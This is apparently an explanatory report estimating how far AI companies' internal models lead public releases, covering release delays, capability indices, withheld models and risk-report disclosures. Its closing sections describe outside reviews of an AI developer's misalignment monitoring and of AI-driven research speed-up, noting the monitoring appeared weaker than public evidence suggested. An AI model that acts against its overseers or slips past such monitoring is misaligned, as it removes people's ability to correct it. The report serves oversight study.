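# The gap between AI companies' internal capabilities and what the public sees, and how outsiders can estimate it

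## What is the gap, and how can it be expressed?

Companies that build the largest AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use new models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. As a result, the best model at any given time is often one that only its developer can use. The capability gap is the difference in capability between that model and the best one available to the public.

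Outsiders can seldom measure the gap directly, though in late 2026 the companies began to publish some of the figures. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released charts that included three models nobody outside the company could use. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the charts, the strongest of the three scored 186.3 on Anthropic's own index of ability, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best Claude model released by then. The 6.9-point lead is hard to interpret without knowing what a point represents and at what stage of development a model is counted.

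### From training run to release

A language model is first pretrained, which means it learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts at the end of this stage, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it doesn't account for post-training, the next stage. Post-training is mainly reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts and so teaches it to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant.

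Post-training can change a model a lot. According to figures in 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss (about 0.904) and o3's is barely lower (0.902), yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's index.

The later stages can be dated for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the kind of technical document that companies publish alongside a model. It reports that early signs in training pointed to unusually strong abilities, so staff spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, which Anthropic had not done with any earlier model. On 24 February 2026 they opened an early version to widespread internal use. Outside groups then tested it before release, including government bodies, the evaluation nonprofit METR and the research organisation Epoch AI. On 7 April Anthropic published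 the results and began a restricted release, giving the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. It decided against general release mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Mythos Preview became an internal capability on 24 February. Before then it was a promising training run that nobody could use for work. Measuring the gap from publication would leave out the six weeks in which employees already had the model. This stage is usually called internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". In April the partners gained access but the public did not, so the model still counted as internal for the purpose of measuring the gap.

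A company saves many snapshots of a model during training. The version that staff received in February was an early snapshot, but most of the published scores are for the final one. Assuming that the model could already achieve those scores on the first day of internal use will probably overstate the gap a little.

### Delay, gap and lag

Three quantities are easy to confuse. Release delay is the time between a model's first internal use and its public release. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the best internal model and the best public one on a given date. Information lag is the time between people inside a company learning a fact about a model and outsiders learning it, whether or not the model is ever released.

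For Mythos Preview, the information lag was much shorter than the release delay. Its test scores reached the public within six weeks of its first internal use, but its release was delayed indefinitely. Publishing the scores did not close the capability gap, because the public still could not use the model. OpenAI's o3 is a milder case. Epoch AI's model table dates its publication to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, almost four months later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses a more recent case, a set of loss figures from OpenAI that includes an internal model outsiders cannot use.

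The lag can also last years longer than the delay. Anthropic's first Claude model dates from March 2023, but its pretraining loss, 0.313, became public only with Kaplan's charts in December 2026. Some facts stay internal even after outsiders have inspected them. Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

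Some outsiders also see more than others. METR (2026) published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, on 9 November, based on observations it had made by 23 September. For almost seven weeks, a few testers knew roughly how capable the model was while other outsiders had to guess.

### Scoring models in points

To measure the gap one needs a scale that can hold models which took different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets one from item response theory, a method that psychologists use to compare people who sat different exams. Every model has an ability C. Every benchmark, meaning a standard set of test problems, has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score of the model on the benchmark is then

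score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and a computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should get half marks on it. No model has to take every test, though fewer tests mean a less certain result. Only the difference between C and D enters the formula, so the zero point and the size of a unit are conventions. On Epoch AI's scale GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, stands at exactly 150, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, at 158.2.

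With an invented steepness of 0.1, a model with ability 150 scores 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 150, and one with ability 158 scores 69%, which is a clear difference. On an easier benchmark of difficulty 120, the same two models score 95% and 98%, and a few faulty questions could hide the difference. This makes the gap harder to measure, because the strongest internal model is the one most likely to be too capable for the existing tests. Anthropic reports that most benchmarks in its collection were below Mythos Preview's level, which left the model's ability score with wide error bars.

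That score was on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. Anthropic fitted Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few models and tests appear in both Anthropic's data and Epoch's, so the two datasets are only loosely linked, and Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 are 5.2 points apart in Epoch AI's table (142.0 and 147.3), but 8.5 points apart in Anthropic's December figures (140.5 and 149). Subtracting a public ECI score from an internal AECI score could therefore produce an error as large as the gap itself.

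Points can be converted into months, but the rate varies. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. It compares those 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months. Both figures can be right because the frontier advances in jumps made by different companies. The pace also changes over time. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. On Anthropic's scale, a summary of the system card titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists slopes of 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 after it. A six-point lead would equal more than four and a half months at the older pace and two and a half at the newer one.

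### Scoring models in hours

METR uses a different measure, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. The tasks include writing a script that converts data from one format to another, which takes a person 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading-strategy testing program by a factor of about thirty, which takes eight hours. Models then attempted the same tasks. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

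A horizon of five hours describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. The figure is also imprecise. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

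By May 2026 METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models well, and METR marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, put the time horizon of the best public models at about a human work week and found that it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The update added longer tasks, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

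Measured by time horizon, the gap is the ratio of the internal model's horizon to that of the best public model. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a company whose internal model has twice the public horizon is 3.6 months ahead, and one with four times the horizon is 7.2 months ahead. This conversion assumes that every doubling is equally hard, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives evidence against that. Its reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

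### How delay turns into a gap

Release delay and capability gap are linked by simple arithmetic. Suppose a company finishes a better model every T months, each model adds g points to the one before, and each reaches the public H months after staff begin to use it. The models still waiting on any date are those finished in the previous H months. The company finishes 1/T models a month and each waits H months, so on average H/T models are waiting. (In the study of queues this is Little's law, and it also holds for irregular intervals, as long as T and H are averages.) Every waiting model puts another g points between the company and the public, so

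mean capability gap = g × H/T

Let g be 3 points, T three months and H two months, and let the company and the public start level at 150.

| Months | Best internal model | Best public model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 153 | 150 | 3 |
| 2 to 3 | 153 | 153 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 156 | 153 | 3 |
| 5 to 6 | 156 | 156 | 0 |

The company is 3 points ahead two thirds of the time and level otherwise, so the gap averages 2 points, although it is never 2 at any given moment. If the delay grows to four months, the company is never level. It has two unreleased models for one month in every three and one for the other two months, so the average gap rises to 4 points.

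Ability grows by g/T points a month, and dividing the mean gap by that rate gives H. The average lead of a company that releases everything, measured in months of progress, therefore equals its release delay, whatever the size of the steps. This makes months a convenient unit for anyone who knows release dates but has no internal scores.

The gap is largest the day before a release and gone the day after, so its rise and fall matter as much as its average. Anthropic's December figures show how much an estimate depends on the date and the models compared. The company's unreleased model from September, at 181.8, is 4.4 points above Opus 5.5 (177.4), a released model from the same month, but only 2.4 points above Fable 5.2. The unreleased model from November is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. An estimate of the gap that gives no date is hard to prove wrong because it claims so little.

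If a model is never released, its effective delay runs from its first internal use to the day a model at least as good becomes public. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview, 0.250. By that measure, public models caught up with Mythos Preview between three and a little over four months after 24 February. Pretraining loss leaves out the effects of post-training, so this estimate may be too early or too late.

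Withheld models can raise the mean gap considerably. If g stays at 3, T at three months and H at two, but the company releases only every second model, each skipped model has an effective delay of five months, because its successor takes three months to complete and two more to release. The average effective delay is then 3.5 months and the mean gap is 3.5 points. An outsider who timed only the released models would see a two-month delay every time and estimate a mean gap of 2 points.

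The formula is also wrong when a company holds back its largest advances longest, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In a cycle of three models, for example, one might add 5 points and wait four months, while the other two each add 2 points and wait one month. The average gain is still 3 points and the average wait is still two months, but the true mean gap is about 2.7 points, a third more than the formula gives. Both errors tend to make estimates based only on release dates too low.

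### What a single number leaves out

The g × H/T relation compares a company's internal capabilities with its own releases, but the public can choose among every company's products. A company can therefore have a long release delay and add nothing to the gap between the industry and the public. For example, OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 176.4 in Anthropic's figures, measured with publicly available settings. A secret OpenAI model that scored 179 would be 2.6 points ahead of Astra but still slightly behind Fable 5.2.

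The gap also differs between fields. METR found similar time horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires a model to view a screen and operate a computer. Its evaluators judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", meaning those whose results can be checked. That judgment doesn't cover other tasks. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's offices. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI.

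*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that no existing scale of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Scores may rank models correctly but still be a poor measure of how much better one is than the next. If Lewis is right, and nobody has produced a scale that meets this objection, then "6.9 points ahead" is good evidence of a lead but weak evidence of its size. Expressing the gap in months is somewhat safer, because the ranking alone is enough to tell when the public got something as good.

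Finally, people inside a company may get more out of the same model. Stix and colleagues note that internal systems may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the versions sold outside, and that staff can apply them to the most valuable work, such as AI research itself. Anthropic's system card mentions a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview without any safeguards, which the company used in some of its tests. Staff may also have far more computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's remark that companies run their AIs with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public. Wildeford gives no source, and the figure is best read loosely as "vastly more", but it is plausible that companies use more compute than their customers. An index that gives each model one score can't measure this advantage.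 On the day a company releases its best model, the capability gap falls to zero by definition, but its researchers may still be running far more copies of that model, with fewer restrictions, than any customer can.

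## How long did past models stay inside before release?

Companies usually keep a finished model for weeks or months before releasing it to the public. Epoch AI and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) both give that range. A more exact figure is hard to give because the release delay starts on the day staff first use a model, and companies seldom publish that date. Claude Mythos Preview is the only model in the table below with a published date of first internal use, so the count for the others has to start from some other event.

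Most of the testing dates come from the list in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, quoting companies' system cards and testers' reports, and miclchen spot-checked it. The GPT-4 and o1 intervals come from *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The o3 dates come from Epoch AI.

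| Model | Count starts | Count ends | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining ends, August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | about 7 months |
| o1 | Press reports on Q*, November 2023 | Public release of o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | about 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, between January and April 2024 | Public release, June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
| GPT-4o | Outside testers get access, early March 2024 | Public release, 13 May 2024 | about 2.5 months |
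| o3 | Announcement, 20 December 2024 | Public release, 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| GPT-5 | METR gets access, 10 July 2025 | Public release, 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute gets access, 22 September 2025 | Public release, 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute starts testing, 13 November 2025 | Public release, 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
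| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research gets access, 24 January 2026 | Public release, 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Announcement and restricted release, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio starts testing, 2 April 2026 | Public release, 23 April 2026 | 21 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | METR finishes its observations, 23 September 2026 | Public release, 9 November 2026 | 47 days |

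Counting from the end of pretraining overstates how long a company had a usable model before release, because staff can't do much with the model until it has been post-trained. If the count starts when outsiders got access, it is probably too short, because the company must already have had a working version to give them. So the 7 days for Sonnet 4.5 and the 7 months for GPT-4 don't show that Anthropic in 2025 released models thirty times faster than OpenAI did in 2023.

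The history of o1 shows how much the starting event matters. In November 2023 the press reported on a reasoning project at OpenAI known as Q*, and ten months later OpenAI released o1-preview, which came out of that work. But METR, which tested o1-preview before release, received it only on 3 September 2024, nine days before the public did. Ten months is the time from an early research result to a product, and nine days is the time a tester had to wait. The release delay lies somewhere between them. (What the Q* reports were worth as evidence at the time is a separate matter.)

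OpenAI may have had GPT-4 for close to seven months before releasing it. It began recruiting outside experts to test the model in August 2022, the month pretraining ended, so it probably had a version worth testing soon afterwards.

The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends on a single remark. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the model had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier, which means between January and April 2024. Anthropic released the first version in June 2024 and an upgrade under the same name in October, so the gap is two to five months counting to June, or six to nine counting to October. June is the more natural choice, since an upgrade with an unchanged name probably reused the original pretraining. Amodei didn't say whether "training" included post-training.

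The end of pretraining is a second possible starting date for GPT-5.5. Press reports from around 24 March 2026 implied that OpenAI had recently finished pretraining a model code-named Spud, which Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) later identified as GPT-5.5. If the reports were right, OpenAI released the model little more than a month after pretraining ended. That would be very fast, given that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was already testing pre-release versions on 2 April. OpenAI may well have finished pretraining earlier than the reports implied.

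### Claude Mythos Preview

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its best model at the time. Nineteen days later its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, which was considerably stronger. Anthropic decided against a general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In tests it found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

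This was Anthropic's first system card for a model it was not putting on general sale. The company said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, did not require it to hold the model back. Even an outsider who knew the policy well could not have predicted the decision from it.

Buck and Anders say one month passed between the first internal use and the announcement, while Maheshwari and colleagues say "at least six weeks". The dates in the system card are 42 days apart, so the wait was exactly six weeks. A four-week wait would put the first internal use at 10 March, two weeks after the date Anthropic gives. "At least" is fair only if one counts the employees who handled the model during training and the safety review.

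The public got a model of the same class on 9 June, when Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for general use and Mythos 5 as the same model with some safeguards lifted for the Glasswing partners. On the AECI as it stood in June, Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with widely overlapping error ranges. The scores support the estimate from pretraining loss that Anthropic's customers waited 105 days for a model with the general ability of Mythos Preview.

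The release of Fable 5 ended the delay for most uses of the model, but not for cybersecurity, the use that had caused the delay. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a request about hacking, or about certain topics in biology and chemistry, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. As a result, Anthropic reports, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 and slightly ahead of Mythos Preview.

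Anthropic kept this arrangement for the later pairs, releasing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. By the November release, it had widened restricted access so that any organisation doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the Mythos version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

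It is less clear how long staff had these successors. Anthropic mentions "extensive internal use" of Mythos 5 before its release and drew examples of its mistakes from 886 everyday tasks. This shows that employees had it early, but not how early. For Mythos 5.2, the only figure is a minimum of 47 days, based on METR's observations.

### How long outside testers had each model

Testing windows are easier to find than internal dates, because testers often publish them.

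| Model | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or 3 weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | under 1 week |
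| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Only GPT-5 is known to come close. METR received it exactly 20 business days before release, though METR's testing took three weeks. Google DeepMind gave testers Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in 2024, which may or may not have been enough. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

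A short safety-testing window doesn't imply a short delay before release. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 on 9 April, two weeks before OpenAI released it. Commercial partners may also have a model for longer than safety testers. Axios reports that some Nvidia employees tried GPT-5.5 for several weeks before its release.

The list is also incomplete. Many companies had outsiders test a model but never said for how long, and miclchen warns that the cases with published dates may not be typical. Testers may also receive an earlier version than the one the company eventually sells.

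### Models that are missing from the average

Even with the date of first internal use for every released model, an outsider would underestimate the average time models stay inside, because withheld models such as Mythos Preview would be missing. Anthropic said in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, including Model 2. Not every unreleased model adds to the gap between internal and public capabilities. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered a second unreleased model, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The public already had Fable 5 by then, so that model did not put the company further ahead.

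Unreleased models are a separate problem because we know only their minimum delay. Statisticians call such observations censored. Anthropic's unreleased model from September 2026, for example, was at least two months old when Kaplan published its score on 4 December, so its release delay will be longer than that by an unknown amount.

The example of a hypothetical company with six models shows how each problem affects the average. The company never releases Model D, so the table gives its effective delay.

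| Model | Status today | Months waited so far | Eventual delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Released | 1 | 1 |
| B | Released | 2 | 2 |
| C | Released | 3 | 3 |
| D | Never released, but the public now has an equal | 8 | 8 |
| E | Still waiting | 3 | 7 |
| F | Still waiting | 1 | 3 |

The true average is 4 months. Counting only the released models gives 2. Adding D raises the estimate to 3.5, which is still too low. Adding E and F at their present ages lowers it to 3, because this treats two unfinished waits as though they had ended today.

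A simple correction is to count all the waiting time but divide only by the number of waits that have ended:

mean delay ≈ total months waited so far / number of waits that have ended

For this company, the formula gives 18/4, or 4.5 months, which is a little high but closer to the truth than 3. The formula assumes that a model has the same chance of release in every month it waits, which is wrong if companies hold back their strongest models longest. It also doesn't account for models that outsiders have never heard of.

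### Did competition shorten the delay?

Writing after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Buck and Anders argue that companies now release models fairly soon after training and testing them, largely because of competition. They think OpenAI could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4.

To test whether release delays have shortened, one should compare intervals that start from the same kind of event. The time from the end of pretraining to release fell from seven months for GPT-4 to two to five months for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if Amodei meant pretraining, and to perhaps one month for GPT-5.5. The time from outside testers' first access to release was ten weeks for GPT-4o, four weeks for GPT-5, 12 days for Opus 4.6 and three weeks for GPT-5.5. Both series suggest that delays were shorter by early 2026, but the fall was not steady. In 2024, METR received o1-mini,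 the smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o1-preview, only 15 days before release. The drop from seven months to one also depends on using GPT-4 as the starting point and on uncertain press reports about GPT-5.5.

Another reason for caution is that recent delays look short even when nothing has changed. Suppose half of all models wait one month before release and half wait six, so the average is always 3.5 months. In December, an observer looks at the models that staff first used after the start of September. Those released so far all waited one month, because the models with a six-month wait have not been released yet. The average therefore seems to have dropped to one month. Anyone judging the newest models in the spring of 2026 could have made this mistake.

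Mythos Preview is the clearest exception to the claim. A comparable model became public 15 weeks after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally, a longer interval than most in the first table, and Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Buck and Anders point out in a footnote that Anthropic published its test results early, but early publication shortened the information lag but not the release delay. On the evidence so far, delays shortened for ordinary releases, but a company with a strong reason to hold back its best model could still do so.

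It is harder to tell whether competition was the cause. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, notes that GPT-5.5 came only six weeks after GPT-5.4 and takes this as a sign of intense competition for business customers. But the interval between releases doesn't show how long each model was held back. A company could release a model every six weeks and still hold each for six months, with about four models waiting at any time. Goldman also describes a move towards small, continuous updates, which could shorten delays even if no company were hurrying. An update to an existing model needs less new training and perhaps less testing than a model built from scratch, so there is less to do between the first working version and the release.

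## What have companies disclosed about unreleased models?

Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover every model it runs, including those it uses only internally. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February, and the company expected to publish a new one every three to six months. The August edition is especially useful for estimating the capability gap because it includes test scores for a model that Anthropic had no plans to release.

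### Model 1 and Model 2

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses two unreleased models, called Model 1 and Model 2. According to thezvi, Model 1 is the weaker of the two, and Anthropic did not expect even its own staff to use it widely. Employees used Model 2 heavily, alongside Mythos 5, to write code, generate training data and do other engineering work. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

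thezvi reads a lot into that comparison. The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was worth several ordinary releases, so if Anthropic chose it as the yardstick, Model 2 may be more than one release ahead of Mythos 5. This is weak evidence. Anthropic gave only an upper limit, and a model slightly better than Mythos 5 would also be well below it.

How much the public is missing also depends on why Anthropic kept Model 2 internal. Anthropic describes the model as exploratory, which doesn't settle the reason. thezvi suggests that it may be specialised for internal work, or that Anthropic may have feared that a release would enable misuse or help rivals speed up. If Model 2 is specialised, customers may be missing little they would use. If Anthropic held it back because it was too capable, the gap is probably larger than it appears from general test scores.

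Anthropic also introduced Model 2 in stages, first allowing limited use in settings with better controls. The model therefore has at least two possible dates of first internal use, and the release delay for such a model depends on which date the company reports. The review before internal use was short and relied mostly on earlier snapshots, so Anthropic's own knowledge of the model was also slightly out of date.

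### Why two tests gave different gaps

Anthropic measured the models on the AECI, its general index of ability, and on CoBench, where a model has to work out the root causes of real problems that the company's staff had solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85% on CoBench.

| Model | AECI | CoBench | Public access in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 54.8% | Selected partners only |
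| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 50.3% | Yes, as Fable 5, with more safeguards |
| Model 2 | about 162.8 | 62.8% | None |

Model 2 scores about 1.5 points higher on the AECI than Mythos 5, and therefore than Fable 5. thezvi converts this into about a month of progress, which is right at the pace before Opus 4.5 (15.5 points a year). At the faster pace since then (28.8 points a year), the lead is less than three weeks. The lead may not be real, because the error ranges for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 overlap widely even though their scores are 2.4 points apart. If Model 2 has a similar error range, a 1.5-point difference is well within the error.

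CoBench scores suggest a much larger gap. Model 2 scored 12.5 percentage points higher than Mythos 5, more than a third of the distance from Mythos 5's score to 85%.

The index's scoring formula helps to show whether the two results conflict. Solving it for ability gives the difference between two models with scores p and q on the same benchmark of steepness a:

difference in ability = [ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))] / a

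For Model 2 and Mythos 5, the numerator is 0.51. With the earlier example's steepness of 0.1, Model 2 would lead Mythos 5 by 5.1 points. For the lead to be 1.5 points, CoBench's steepness would have to be about 0.34, meaning that small differences in ability would produce large differences in score. That is possible, so the sizes of the two gaps don't necessarily conflict.

The order of the older models is harder to explain. Mythos Preview scores higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench but lower on the AECI, even though the formula gives the more able model the higher expected score at any steepness. Either chance reversed the order on one of the tests, or the models have different strengths that a single score can't represent.

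Chance is a plausible explanation. If CoBench had 400 problems, a score near 50% would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores would have one of about 3.5. The lead of Mythos Preview over Mythos 5, 4.5 points, is only slightly larger than that. Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 is three and a half times as large as the standard error, so chance is unlikely to account for it. (These errors would be somewhat smaller if the models tended to fail on the same problems.)

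Anthropic also removed the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which spreads the scores of stronger models further apart. Suppose Anthropic had started with 1,000 problems and removed 500, all of which Mythos 5 and Model 2 could solve. On the full set, they would score about 75% and 81%, and the 12.5-point difference between them would shrink to about 6. But the filter can't explain why Mythos Preview beats Mythos 5, because it removed only problems that Mythos Preview was good at.

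The last explanation is specialisation. thezvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for a narrower purpose and so did not train it in many general skills. If so, the AECI understates the model's value to the company. CoBench is closer to the work Anthropic's researchers do, so it is the better guide to how much Model 2 might speed up their research, while the AECI is better for judging how much an ordinary customer would gain from the model. An estimate of the gap based on only one of these tests could easily be wrong for the other purpose.

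### How old the information was

Anthropic published its August report on the 14th, and it covered the situation up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report's newest information was therefore 30 days old when it came out.

The information then kept getting older until the next disclosure. If each report is 30 days out of date when it is published and reports come out every three months, readers who rely on them have information that is one to four months old, or two and a half on average. With six months between reports, the information is one to seven months old, or four on average. Many recent release delays were a few weeks, according to the figures in the last section, so a company could develop, use and release a model between two reports.

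The February report shows how quickly such a document can go out of date. In it, Anthropic named Opus 4.6 as its most capable model and the one its staff used most. On 24 February, employees began widespread use of Mythos Preview, which was far stronger. Anyone who relied on the report in March would have concluded that Anthropic's internal models were not significantly ahead of its products, when the gap was one of the largest the company has disclosed.

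### What METR found in the private version

Anthropic also gives some outside reviewers a fuller version of its risk reports. METR reviewed the sections of the February and August reports on automated research, meaning AI that does research and development with little human help. Anthropic treats this as a risk because AI systems that improve their successors could speed up progress until it is too fast to control.

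In its review of the February edition, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. The company had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. The absence of reports was useful evidence only because the model was on sale. If a similar survey had been the main evidence about Model 2, outsiders could not have checked it against customers' experience.

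The main question in the August review was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI automation doubles the pace of progress, compared with the pace before AI began to help. The company regards this as an early warning of much faster growth. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the review. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

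METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but concludes that they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was consistent with the private estimate, but it left out most of the uncertainty. If the estimate had been 1.95 with a standard error of 0.3, for example, there would have been a 43% chance that the true speed-up was above 2, or a little less if Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high. Few people who read "not yet" would guess that the chance was that high. Anthropic did warn in the public version, as Axios reported, that it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered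 improvements in its models.

METR published its review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date that the August report described. Until then, the public had only Anthropic's wording to go on. Anthropic can also revise the threshold, as it did between the February and August reports. Outsiders tracking research speed-up over time should therefore follow the underlying estimate, because a change in the threshold's definition could make a model appear to cross it or stay below it.

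Another METR team reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they worked only from the internal version of the report and that Anthropic could have redacted their review or blocked its publication, but made no redactions. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In both reviews, the private material was less reassuring than the public text. Two reviews of one company's report can't establish a general rule, but they are a reason to consider that a model described as "below the threshold" may be only just below it.

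### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

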